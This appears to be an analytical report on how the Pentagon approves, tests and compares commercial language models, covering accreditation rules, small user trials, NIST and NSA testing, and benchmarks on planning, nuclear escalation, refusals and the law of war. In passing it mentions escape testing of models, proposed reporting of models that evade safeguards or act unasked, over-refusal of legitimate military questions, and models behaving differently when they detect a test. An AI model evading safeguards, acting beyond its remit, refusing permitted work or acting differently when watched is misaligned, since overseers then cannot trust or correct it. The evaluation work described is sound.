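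The one reported exception concerns containment. A former defense official who had worked on such tests told Tucker that DISA builds the environment for a model, while the NSA looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. An escape test partly tests the model's behavior, because an agent that tries to get around restrictions poses a different risk from one that stops. But it mainly tests whether the environment can contain the model. The official, who was anonymous, did not describe the NSA's methods or say what would count as a failure.

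The authorizing official for an intelligence system can refuse to approve it until someone has measured how often the model makes things up. DISA's guide does not require this measurement, and because these decisions are rarely public, there is no way to know how often officials insist on it.

The Pentagon's announcements sometimes conflate security with accuracy. Right after citing the level 5 certification, the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) says that Gemini's connection to Google Search makes its outputs reliable and "dramatically reduces" the risk of hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. The release gives no test results for this product feature, and the level 5 certification does not support the claim, although letting a model look things up often does help.

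Security assessors can reasonably leave model behavior to others, because testing it is harder and takes different skills. Even developers don't fully understand how their models will respond in some situations, according to a person familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations with AI companies, cited in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. The source contrasted this with checking whether a metal can withstand a given heat.

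### When the vendor changes the model

A vendor must give the Pentagon 30 days' notice before making a significant change to an approved service. DISA reviews the change and informs the offices that use the service. After the change, an outside firm reassesses the service's security and writes a new report. If the vendor makes an unapproved change that affects the risk, DISA can revoke the provisional authorization.

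Whether approval carries over to a new model therefore depends on whether the switch is a "significant change". DISA describes this as a change likely to affect a system's security state. FedRAMP defines it as a change to the scope of the authorization or to its boundary, meaning the set of machines, software and connections it covers. Neither definition mentions models. A vendor that replaces only the file of weights, keeping the same machines and connections, could argue that the boundary is intact and the approval still holds. If the new model can also browse the web or run programs, the change is probably significant.

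Either interpretation creates a problem. If new weights do not count, a model's behavior can change for every user without any new review under these rules. The June 2026 presidential memorandum partly addresses this by requiring agencies to ensure that no company materially changes a system without government approval. If new weights do count, the notice period alone uses up the 30 days that Hegseth's January strategy allows for deploying a newly released model. A vendor could avoid this by giving notice before the public release, which seems feasible, though it would have to tell the government about unreleased products.

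A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that ChatGPT launched on GenAI.mil with GPT-5.4 Terra, and that the company's latest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, would arrive "soon". The Department of War also said it would add features to ChatGPT Mil over time. Some of these, such as new connections to other systems, may need their own review.

In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth listed the approval process, known as "authority to operate", among the barriers that the Pentagon would now treat as operational risks, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Much of that process rests on the Pentagon's own instructions rather than statute, so his Barrier Removal Board could probably waive a good deal of it. It is not publicly known whether the board has done so for a language model.

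### How long approval took on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil shows how long it can take to bring in a new vendor. All three of its products are approved for level 5.

| Product | Announced for GenAI.mil | Available | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | December 9, 2025 | December 9, 2025 | 0 |
| Grok for Government | December 22, 2025 | August 31, 2026 | 252 |
| ChatGPT Mil | February 9, 2026 | August 31, 2026 | 203 |

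Officials had expected to move much faster. The Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* (dated from Chu, 2025, *Pentagon taps Musk's xAI to boost sensitive government workflows, support military operations*) gave early 2026 as the target for Grok, and in his January speech Hegseth promised it "later this month". OpenAI announced its own plans in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In mid-June it still expected a debut in "early July" (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*), but it missed that date by almost two months.

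The 30-day goal counts from a model's public release, while these delays count from the Pentagon's announcement of a deal, so they don't directly measure whether the goal was met. Grok could have taken 252 days to reach the portal and still arrived in a version less than 30 days old. The goal makes most sense for a vendor whose service is already approved and who only needs to replace one model with the next. The former official who spoke to Tucker called preparing a model for the portal "arduous". The work included finding computing capacity, tracking users and their security conditions, and compiling the data the model would use.

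Gemini's figure of zero days is also misleading, because the Pentagon announced the model only when it was ready. A fairer starting point may be July 14, 2025, when CDAO announced its awards to all the companies. From that date, Gemini took 148 days and the other two took 413. Google had a clear advantage because it owns a cloud with a level 5 provisional authorization, so it could put its model in an environment that DISA had already assessed. OpenAI and xAI are mainly model developers. According to Tucker, work on a version of ChatGPT for controlled information began only in February 2026.

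Accreditation was probably not the only cause of the delay. The Pentagon was negotiating terms of use with several developers that winter. xAI also merged with SpaceX during the wait. DISA reviews any change in the ownership of an approved cloud provider and asks for six months' notice. If xAI's service or its host came under that rule, the merger could have added work. No official has said how much of the time went to security testing and how much to engineering or contracts.

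### How Claude came to be alone on classified networks

Anthropic benefited from early approval on classified networks. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that Claude was available within Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud, in an environment with level 6 approval. Anthropic therefore did not have to build its own secret-level cloud, and Palantir already had military customers for its software.

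More than a year later, in February 2026, Axios reported that Claude was still the only model available in the military's classified systems, through the partnership with Palantir. Axios also reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available on unclassified systems, although GenAI.mil had only Gemini at the time. OpenAI told Axios that moving into classified work would require a new or modified agreement.

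During that period, accreditation in effect determined which model analysts could use. An analyst on a secret network could not pick Gemini for one task and Claude for another, and could not have switched right away even if a test had ranked Gemini higher. Claude's presence there is therefore only weak evidence that the Pentagon had compared it with its rivals and found it best, though it isn't evidence of the opposite either. Anthropic made a version for national security users and sought out partners with access, and Palantir may well have chosen Claude for its quality.

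The early approval also made Claude harder to remove. While the Pentagon was threatening to replace it, a senior official admitted to Axios that doing so would be massively disruptive. Any replacement needed its own authorization for classified data and an agreement on terms, so negotiations with the other three companies became more urgent. By September 2026, Michael said, most classified work had moved to other models.

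## What do agencies measure when they compare models?

In early March 2026, three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, the Pentagon began testing possible replacements for Claude with 25 of its staff. A senior official described the trial anonymously to Bloomberg in May, and The Star also ran the story, as *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic*. The trial appears to be the only comparison of rival models for military operations that the Pentagon has described in public.

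### The trial with 25 users

The 25 were "power users", people who already relied heavily on the Pentagon's AI tools. They came from five theater commands, the headquarters that run operations in different parts of the world. They tried models from OpenAI, Google and possibly other companies on a platform separate from Maven. The official said the Pentagon wanted to know which models the users favored and which best supported operations, but did not explain how the trial would distinguish preference from effectiveness.

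The two early findings were that the models responded differently to the same prompts and that users got better results when they varied the prompts by model. The official declined to share metrics or interim rankings but said the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation. As of early December, no results appear to be public.

The first finding is weaker than it sounds, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random and can give different answers to the same prompt. A difference between two vendors' models is informative only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same model.

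The finding about prompts is more useful, but it also raises a fairness problem. Claude had been the only model on classified systems for over a year, so prompts that staff had written for it could put its rivals at a disadvantage. Tailoring the prompts to each model removes that disadvantage, but the trial then partly measures how much work went into the prompts. The simplest remedy is to spend the same amount of time adjusting the prompts for each model.

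The trial probably had little to do with which companies got onto classified networks. The Pentagon announced its eight agreements on May 1, before it had final results, and one was with Reflection, which had not released a model. Anthropic was already excluded. The trial could still affect which model staff use for which job, since the official said that certain models might work better in certain scenarios. The official did not say whether the users also tried Claude as a baseline. If they didn't, the Pentagon could use the trial to rank the replacements but not to measure what it gained or lost by switching from Claude.

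### What 25 opinions can establish

Suppose each of the 25 tries two models and names a favorite, and one model wins 16 to 9. A group this small often produces such a split by luck. The table therefore gives a 95% interval for each result, the range of true preferences among all power users that fits reasonably well with the votes. The intervals are calculated with Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples.

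| Split | 95% interval for the true share preferring the winner | Chance of a split at least this uneven if users have no real preference |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 9 | 45% to 80% | 23% |
| 17 to 8 | 48% to 83% | 11% |
| 18 to 7 | 52% to 86% | 4.3% |
| 20 to 5 | 61% to 91% | 0.4% |

The last column comes from treating each vote as a coin toss. In 25 tosses, the chance of 18 or more heads is about 2.2%, and the chance of 18 or more of either heads or tails is about 4.3%. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, so one model would need at least 18 of the 25 votes for its lead to be significant.

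A trial this size would also miss real differences. If 70% of all power users preferred one model, a group of 25 would give it the required 18 votes only about half the time. Comparing three models means testing three pairs, and the usual correction for multiple comparisons raises the requirement to 19 votes. If each command supplied five users, even a unanimous vote within one command would be weak evidence, because five coin flips all match one time in 16. The trial therefore can't show that one command needs a different model from another.

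Additional judgments from the same user add less information than judgments from new users, because one person's judgments are not independent. A person who likes short answers, for example, will tend to pick them every time. If 25 users each compare 40 pairs of answers, they make 1,000 judgments in all. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between judgments by the same person, statisticians would divide the 1,000 by 1 + 39 × 0.2, or 8.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 114 independent judgments.

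A small trial can still reveal a large difference, such as a model that nearly everyone finds unusable. Experienced users also notice problems that no one thought to test for. But 25 opinions are too few to choose between two good models.

### Preference and accuracy

A larger group would measure preference more precisely, but preference is different from accuracy. Users can see right away whether an answer is clear and well organized, but they often can't tell whether it is true, especially if they asked because they didn't know. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) warns that models write articulate recommendations "complete with precise coordinates and prioritized targets", which encourages operators to defer to them too much. In a preference test, a model that invents a plausible location might well beat a model that says it has none.

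Michael said in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. His remarks have the same weakness and some others. He was comparing new releases with a model that the Pentagon was removing and may have stopped updating. The users presumably knew which model they were using and that their leaders had banned one of them. Speed matters in some military work, but the Pentagon could change a model's speed without changing the model, because speed depends on the hardware, the number of people sharing it and how long the model reasons before it answers.

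The official who spoke to Bloomberg made a more modest claim, that some users had expected to prefer Anthropic and that the Pentagon met less resistance to trying other models than it had feared. Users' willingness to try a replacement doesn't show that they preferred it.

### What a sound comparison needs

A fairer trial would hide the vendors' names. Users would see the answers in the same window and in random order, and the evaluators would remove giveaways such as mentions of a model's maker. Hiding the names matters more than usual when the defense secretary has publicly attacked one of the companies.

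The evaluators would also need questions whose answers they know. For intelligence work, they could give each model the reports that analysts had on a certain date and score its conclusions against what the analysts later established. The material has to be unpublished, because a model may have been trained on published material. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy lieutenant's paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, quotes the AI manual of the Pentagon's operational test office, which already requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data.

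Each model should answer each question several times. A model that is right eight times out of ten may look reliable in a single run, but an analyst who uses it every day will get some wrong answers. Rare failures take far more runs to detect. If a contract allowed one invented source in 10,000 summaries, evaluators would have to check about 30,000 summaries without finding any to be 95% confident that the model met the standard. People could not do that by hand, but software could check whether each cited report exists.

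Finally, the score should reflect how much harm each error would do. For example, in 1,000 summaries, one model might make 40 formatting mistakes and invent one source, while another makes 10 formatting mistakes and invents three. The second model makes fewer errors, 13 against 41. But if an invented source counts as 50 formatting mistakes, the first model has 90 penalty points and the second has 160, so the first is the better choice. The figure of 50 is a judgment about military consequences, and officers should set it before they see the results so that they can't adjust it to favor a model they already like.

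Any ranking would also go out of date quickly. Michael told Bloomberg Television in May that he expected rivals to release models with capabilities similar to Anthropic's best every month or two. If he is right, a ranking from March was of little use by summer, and the Pentagon would gain more from a test it can rerun on every release.

### User counts

The figures the Pentagon does publish are mostly counts of users, and the period they cover isn't always clear. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported in June that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million "daily users", up from 80,000 at its launch in December. Five days later, Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, gave 1.5 million as the number of workers who use the portal, without mentioning daily use. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost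 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, put the total at almost 1.7 million in early July. A later figure of more than 2 million covers a single week.

The looser reading of the June number is more plausible, because the portal serves about 3 million people and half of them are unlikely to have been using it every day within six months.

Counts like these also include people whose bosses told them to use the tools. One official told Vincent about an "edict" that staff may not bring in any product they haven't run through AI at least once. The official wanted to force people to learn, which is sensible, but counting the resulting prompts doesn't show whether the model helped.

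Usage data from GenAI.mil could become more informative now that it has three models instead of just Gemini. CDAO could assign each new user a model at random for the first month and then see how many switch. With 10,000 users per model, the margin of error on the share who switch from each one would be about one percentage point, compared with nearly 20 points with 25 people. Switching rates would still only measure preference, but they would do so much better than raw usage counts, which partly reflect which model arrived first and which one the portal opens by default.

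### The Pentagon's own testers

CDAO buys the models, so it is the obvious body to run better comparisons. When reporters asked in 2025 how it had vetted them, its reply about "risk management practices" drew criticism for leaving out the word "testing". DefenseScoop reported that Shanahan wanted the office to say plainly that it would work with all four companies to understand how they test and red-team their models (deliberately try to make them fail).

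An office can manage risk with forms, approvals and limits on use without ever running a test that a model could fail. Khlaaf said that an independent assessment of companies' claims had always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. She accepted that some experimental contracts might not need one, but she did not accept this for contracts that CDAO itself had tied to "critical national security challenges".

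Anthropic's reply to DefenseScoop shows why a buyer needs independent tests. A company official cited the MASK leaderboard to support the claim that Anthropic's models were the least likely on the market to hallucinate, but MASK measures whether a model will lie under pressure, not whether it gets facts wrong. Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had given the Pentagon their models' weights, which would let the government examine the models much more thoroughly. Anthropic said it does not share its weights.

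CDAO has run a larger comparison than the one with 25 users. In January 2025 it reported on a red-teaming pilot in military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared how well three popular language models summarized clinical notes and gave medical advice, and found over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. A buyer could use such evidence, but there is no sign that CDAO used it for the awards it announced six months later.

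The Pentagon's operational test office checks whether equipment works when ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. Its 2024 AI manual divides testing into three stages, which cover the model, the system built around it, and operational use. Courtney finds two gaps. Each armed service decides for itself how much evidence is enough, so one service's approval carries no formal weight with another. The manual also does not require a red-teaming stage, so a model could pass its performance tests and still be easy for an enemy to manipulate. CDAO's responsible AI toolkit might have helped fill such gaps, but the services have not adopted it uniformly.

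Courtney suggests matching the tests to the risk. A chatbot for office work would go through 72 hours of automated checks, an intelligence aid would get a 15-day review, and a targeting system would need a full case for its trustworthiness, backed by test evidence. The proposal is attractive because most staff use the models for low-risk work, where a long test isn't worthwhile. But it would be hard to keep people from using an office chatbot for something riskier.

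Even with better rules, the test office would probably have little influence on the choice of vendor, because it usually tests systems that a program has already chosen. Its results matter more for deciding whether to field a system widely. The Pentagon also halved the office in 2025, and Khlaaf took this as a sign that the Pentagon wanted faster adoption without the checks in place since the 1980s.

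Evaluators' workload has grown. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon went from one frontier AI vendor on its most highly classified networks to eight without adding evaluators or test facilities to match. If only four of those companies release a new model every two months, evaluators face 24 models a year. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has not reported on their progress. In November, an anonymous source told Vincent that several senior positions in the renamed CDAO were vacant.

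Outside analysts disagree about whether the White House has improved matters. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the June presidential memorandum as a turn toward caution, partly because it calls for "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing. But Kane and Chaudhry argue that it neither makes any office responsible for this assurance work nor funds it. Their argument seems stronger for now. Although the memorandum requires two intelligence officials to supply testing methods, someone still has to run the tests.

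### Civilian testing at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that develops measurement methods, has two programs that come closer to a fair comparison of models. One is a platform it announced on July 27, 2026. NIST (2026) says that developers will see how their models perform against others "on the same data using the same metrics". The test data stays hidden, so no one can train a model on it, and NIST will publish the scores.

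So far the platform has only three tasks, in quantum dots, genomics and video. It has no role in selecting military models, and NIST says in its *FAQs* that the results are not endorsements and may not carry over to other tasks. But an agency can bring its own data and have NIST measure top models on it. The Pentagon could submit, for example, a set of logistics problems with known solutions, but not classified material, because NIST protects submissions only as controlled unclassified information.

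In August, NIST also released a draft method for agencies that want to design their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage process for building an assessment around an organization's goals. The method would suit the Pentagon well because a targeting cell and a travel office need different tests, but it doesn't set a passing score.

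NIST's other program, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It had completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations by May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

CAISI is linked to procurement, but on the civilian side. In March 2026 it agreed to support USAi, a GSA platform where agencies can try several companies' models (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*). MeriTalk reports that CAISI will choose and interpret the benchmarks and do hands-on testing. GSA says employees can explore the models "prior to making procurement decisions", but neither agency has shown that a test result changed a purchase.

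Outsiders may also see less of CAISI's work in future. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about press reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings, and asked them to let it publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). If the center stopped publishing, the Pentagon could still read the results, but Congress and competing vendors could not check whether the Pentagon's choices were consistent with them.

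### The NSA's classified benchmark

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gives the NSA and two civilian departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", chiefly their skill at hacking. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners.

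Early access is voluntary, but Breaking Defense points out that companies can't opt out of the assessment itself and may never learn the result. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA decides through a benchmark "you can't see or contest". Secrecy prevents developers from training their models to do well on the benchmark's questions, but it also leaves companies with no way to correct a wrong score.

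The order does not mention procurement, and a hacking score would be an awkward basis for it. A model with a high score is more useful to the NSA but also more dangerous on an office network if someone misuses it. The score is weak evidence of how well the model summarizes a report. The early-access program leaves out open models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), so it would not cover the kind of model that Reflection makes. The NSA could still download and test such a model once it is public.

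The benchmark may matter more for what the NSA buys for itself. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026) describes the aim as getting the best AI technology into the agency faster. By then the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks, even though the Pentagon had excluded the company. That suggests capability mattered a lot in the NSA's choice, but no scores are public. Kosiba did not say which models the agency uses, and it was unclear in August whether the early-access program was fully running.

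Congress has required the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set risk-based testing standards for publicly available models that run in classified environments, according to ETO AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*. Agencies could use these standards to decide whether to admit a model, if the officer attaches passing scores to them.

### Evidence from failures in use

Tests before a purchase will miss some problems, so a buyer also needs to learn about those that appear afterward. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed a bill that would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to report such problems. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the companies would have to disclose cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took actions without being asked. They would have seven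 days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior, and 72 hours to report a security incident such as stolen weights. They would also certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

Vendors' reports of failures in their own models would be hard to compare, because a company that looks harder for problems will find more of them. An official who counted reports would penalize the most careful company. The Pentagon could avoid this by turning each reported failure into a test and running it on every vendor's model, including those whose makers had reported nothing.

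## How do competing models differ on military tasks?

The Pentagon has not released results from its own comparison of rival models, but outside researchers have published tests of models on operational planning, nuclear crises, sensitive military questions and the law of war.

A buyer can't learn much from the gap between vendors in such a test without also knowing how much models from the same vendor differ. An agency that signs with a company will use several of its models over the life of the contract. If those models differ from one another as much as the vendors do, a test of current models can show which model to install now, but not which company to rely on.

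### Planning an operation

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, came out in October and covers mission analysis. In this first step of US military planning, a staff reads all the orders and reports and defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents that contain gaps and contradictions. In one, American forces are protecting Cuban civilians while the president also wants plans for regime change, and the planners have to keep the two tasks separate.

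Twenty models each wrote at least three briefs per crisis. An OpenAI model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements that the experts wrote. A brief earned 2, 5 or 9 points for each requirement it met, depending on importance, and lost 5 or 9 points for specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Its score was its total divided by the maximum, so a perfect brief scored 1.

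Muse Spark 1.3, from Meta, came first with 0.57 and got 62% of the items right. Grok 4.6 scored 0.54 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.51. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.08, which is too large to rank the three reliably. Opus 5 beat Sonnet 5, a lower-tier Anthropic model, by 0.12, twice the gap between Opus 5 and Muse Spark. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.4 by almost as much. The gap between the GPT models matters in practice because GenAI.mil added ChatGPT in August with a version of GPT-5.4.

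The models' main failing was omission. They met 58% of the requirements whose answer was in a single document, but only 33% of those that required a judgment not stated in any document. In one crisis, the documents named seven partner governments, but Opus 5 wrote only of "willing regional partners". The phrase is not false, so a user in a preference trial would probably not notice the omission, but a staff could not plan from it. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest of the listed mistakes, about three per brief, but came fifth on coverage. Agencies that worry most about false statements might therefore choose a different model than agencies that worry most about omissions.

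Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, a data and evaluation company. Meta, which made the top model, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. The ranking barely changed when a Google model regraded the briefs, so biased grading is unlikely, but the choice of questions could still be biased. More fundamentally, no human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so nobody knows how far 62% falls short of a competent staff.

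### Nuclear crises

Work on escalation goes back to a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ran countries in a simulation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated and that most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behavior in 12 newer models. These results raised concerns about language models in general, but later tests have been more useful for comparing models.

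Researchers at Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published the largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues), in August 2026. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied which country the model advised. They gave every prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model chose among five options that ranged from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons.

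The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both are Chinese, so the Pentagon could not buy either without a waiver. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed by more than chance would explain. Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats, and every model chose to use the weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Claude never chose to use them, while Gemini did so most often. Gemini also chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers.

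These differences did not extend to other nuclear questions. On whether a country should build nuclear weapons, nearly every answer from every model was no. Claude's crisis responses were among the least forceful, but it rejected arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. A buyer therefore can't call a model "restrained" based on one kind of question.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders against each other in 21 simulated crises, with a total of 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever made a concession.

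| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% |

The percentages are imprecise because each model made only 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself. Claude and Gemini differ by one appearance on tactical use. On strategic threats, the split is nine appearances to four, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 13% of the time.

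The effect of a deadline on a single model was clearer. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances with a deadline. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

Nuclear use appeared in 95% of games in Payne's simulation but in less than 2% of answers in the Jensen test. Repetition explains part of the gap, because the average game had about 31 decisions, and a 2% chance at each would lead to nuclear use in just under half of the games. The rules probably explain more. The side that escalates further gains territory, and enough territory wins the game, so some of the aggression may have been good strategy.

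Neither study compared two generations of a vendor's models, but an older study compared two sizes of the same model. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, all now out of date, on 400 foreign policy scenarios. The smaller version of Meta's Llama 3.1 chose force 26 percentage points more often than the larger one. The models also recommended force more readily to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia, whereas those in the 2026 test chose nuclear options least often for the United States. Both the questions and the models had changed between the tests, so a bias found in one test may not appear in the next.

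### Consistency

An officer usually asks a question once, so it matters whether the model would give the same answer again. In the crisis scenarios of the 2026 nuclear test, a model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of prompts. The figure was 72% for Gemini, 47% for both Claude and GPT, and 25% for DeepSeek. On about a quarter of prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

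An earlier study let models answer in their own words. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) reports that each of the five models tested gave substantially different advice on the same crisis from one run to the next. GPT-4 was the least consistent and GPT-4o mini was among the most consistent, though both are OpenAI models.

A model's advice can also depend on how the odds are worded. A planner could describe the same operation as having a 90% chance of success or a 10% chance of failure. According to *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), such changes often shift a model's advice in high-stakes decisions, usually into or out of "uncertain" and rarely from yes to no. Putting the odds into one standard form before asking the model removed nearly all of the effect. An agency could build that step into its software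 whichever vendor it uses.

### Refusals

Much legitimate military work involves weapons and violence, which commercial models are trained to treat with caution. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models with 221 questions in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. US Army veterans wrote the questions to be realistic and common but also likely to trigger a refusal, so the results overstate how often a model would refuse in ordinary use.

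DeepSeek R1 answered 67% of the questions, the most of any model. Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered between 38% and 42%, and GPT-5.2 answered 4%. Every OpenAI model in the test answered less than 13%, which was below every model from Anthropic, Google and xAI. This is the clearest sign in these experiments of a trait shared across a vendor's models. xAI's results still varied widely, as Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58% of the questions when it replied directly and 17% when it reasoned first.

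The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes models for the military and benefits if commercial models look unsuitable. They keep the questions private, so outsiders can't judge whether every question deserved an answer, but they offer to let military staff audit them. The finding about OpenAI is supported by a law-of-war test described below, in which GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18% of scenarios, compared with 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

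### The law of war

Models answer questions about military rules accurately. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got 95% right, the best Claude model 93%, and even the weakest model 81%. Refusals were rare, perhaps because the researchers had removed violent wording. Most of the models were small or old, but the leading vendors' scores were already too close for the test to help much in choosing between them.

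Models differ widely in how well they apply the laws of war. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. Each model had to recommend a course of action, and military law experts wrote the checklists for scoring the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed the law in 92% of the cases where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. Three models small enough to run on a laptop scored between 31% and 38.5%, and often recommended strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected.

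Disproportionate force was the most common violation, although proportionality is one of the rules that Johns and colleagues tested. A multiple-choice question identifies the rule at issue, but a planner has to notice that a rule applies. A buyer who wants to know whether a model will give lawful advice should therefore test it with scenarios rather than multiple-choice questions.

The order of the top three is less certain. If each scenario counts once, the 3.5-point gap between Claude and GPT is well within the range expected by chance. The three judges, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, were also among the models being tested. Gemini, which was not a judge, came third, though that may be a coincidence.

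Across the nine models that Li and colleagues tested, those that refused more often also tended to comply with the law more often. The rank correlation is about 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. This seems to contradict the paper's conclusion that refusal and legal compliance are "completely decoupled." The most likely reason for the correlation is that bigger models both know more law and have had more safety training. The pattern doesn't hold among the top three, where GPT refused more than twice as often as Claude but broke the law slightly more often.

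### Vendors and versions

Four of the tests allow a comparison of both gaps:

| Test | Measure | Gap between vendors' stronger models | Gap between one vendor's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Planning score, out of 1 | 0.06 (Muse Spark 1.3 and Claude Opus 5) | 0.12 (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) |
| FitzGerald and colleagues | Sensitive questions answered | 37.9 points (Grok 4 and GPT-5.2) | 41.5 points (Grok 4.1 Fast without and with reasoning) |
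| Li and colleagues | Compliance with the law of war | 7.0 points (Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 40.5 points (two sizes of Qwen3.5) |
| Johns and colleagues | Legal and ethics questions correct | 2.1 points (GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku) | 5.8 points (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) |

In each row, models from the same vendor differ more than the stronger models of rival vendors do. Part of this is expected, because some pairs compare a large model with a small or old one. But the two Grok results come from one model family under different settings. An agency that approves "Grok" or "Claude" without naming the exact model and settings leaves open what behavior it will get.

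### How much a buyer can rely on the scores

Published results quickly become outdated. The nuclear test published in August used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the planning test two months later used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Payne wrote in February that newer versions would soon replace his three models and might behave differently.

The researchers also tested public versions of the models, while the military may get different versions, such as Claude Gov. Filters outside the model add to the difference. In the planning test, a content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs mid-sentence, including every brief for one of the ten crises. Without those nine, its score matched Opus 5's. A vendor can remove such a filter for a military customer much more easily than it can retrain the model.

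Compressing a model can also change its behavior. Engineers often do this to fit a model on a smaller computer, by storing its weights less precisely. When Li and colleagues compressed the smallest Llama, its compliance with the law fell from 31% to 7.5%. They compressed only small models, so the result may not apply to the large ones that run in data centers, but it is a good reason to test a model as installed.

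Simulated crises may be a poor guide to the advice that real staff receive, because an officer can ask follow-up questions, request more options or ignore the answer. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their arms control questions, models chose it 14 times out of 24 and proposed conditional cooperation instead. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple changes users can make to prompts and settings substantially affected how far models escalated, and argues that this should temper claims that the models are inherently dangerous.

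A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would in actual use. An invented crisis with five lettered options is easier to identify as a test than a packet of staff documents. Comparisons between models would remain valid if testing changed every model's behavior in the same way, but it may not.

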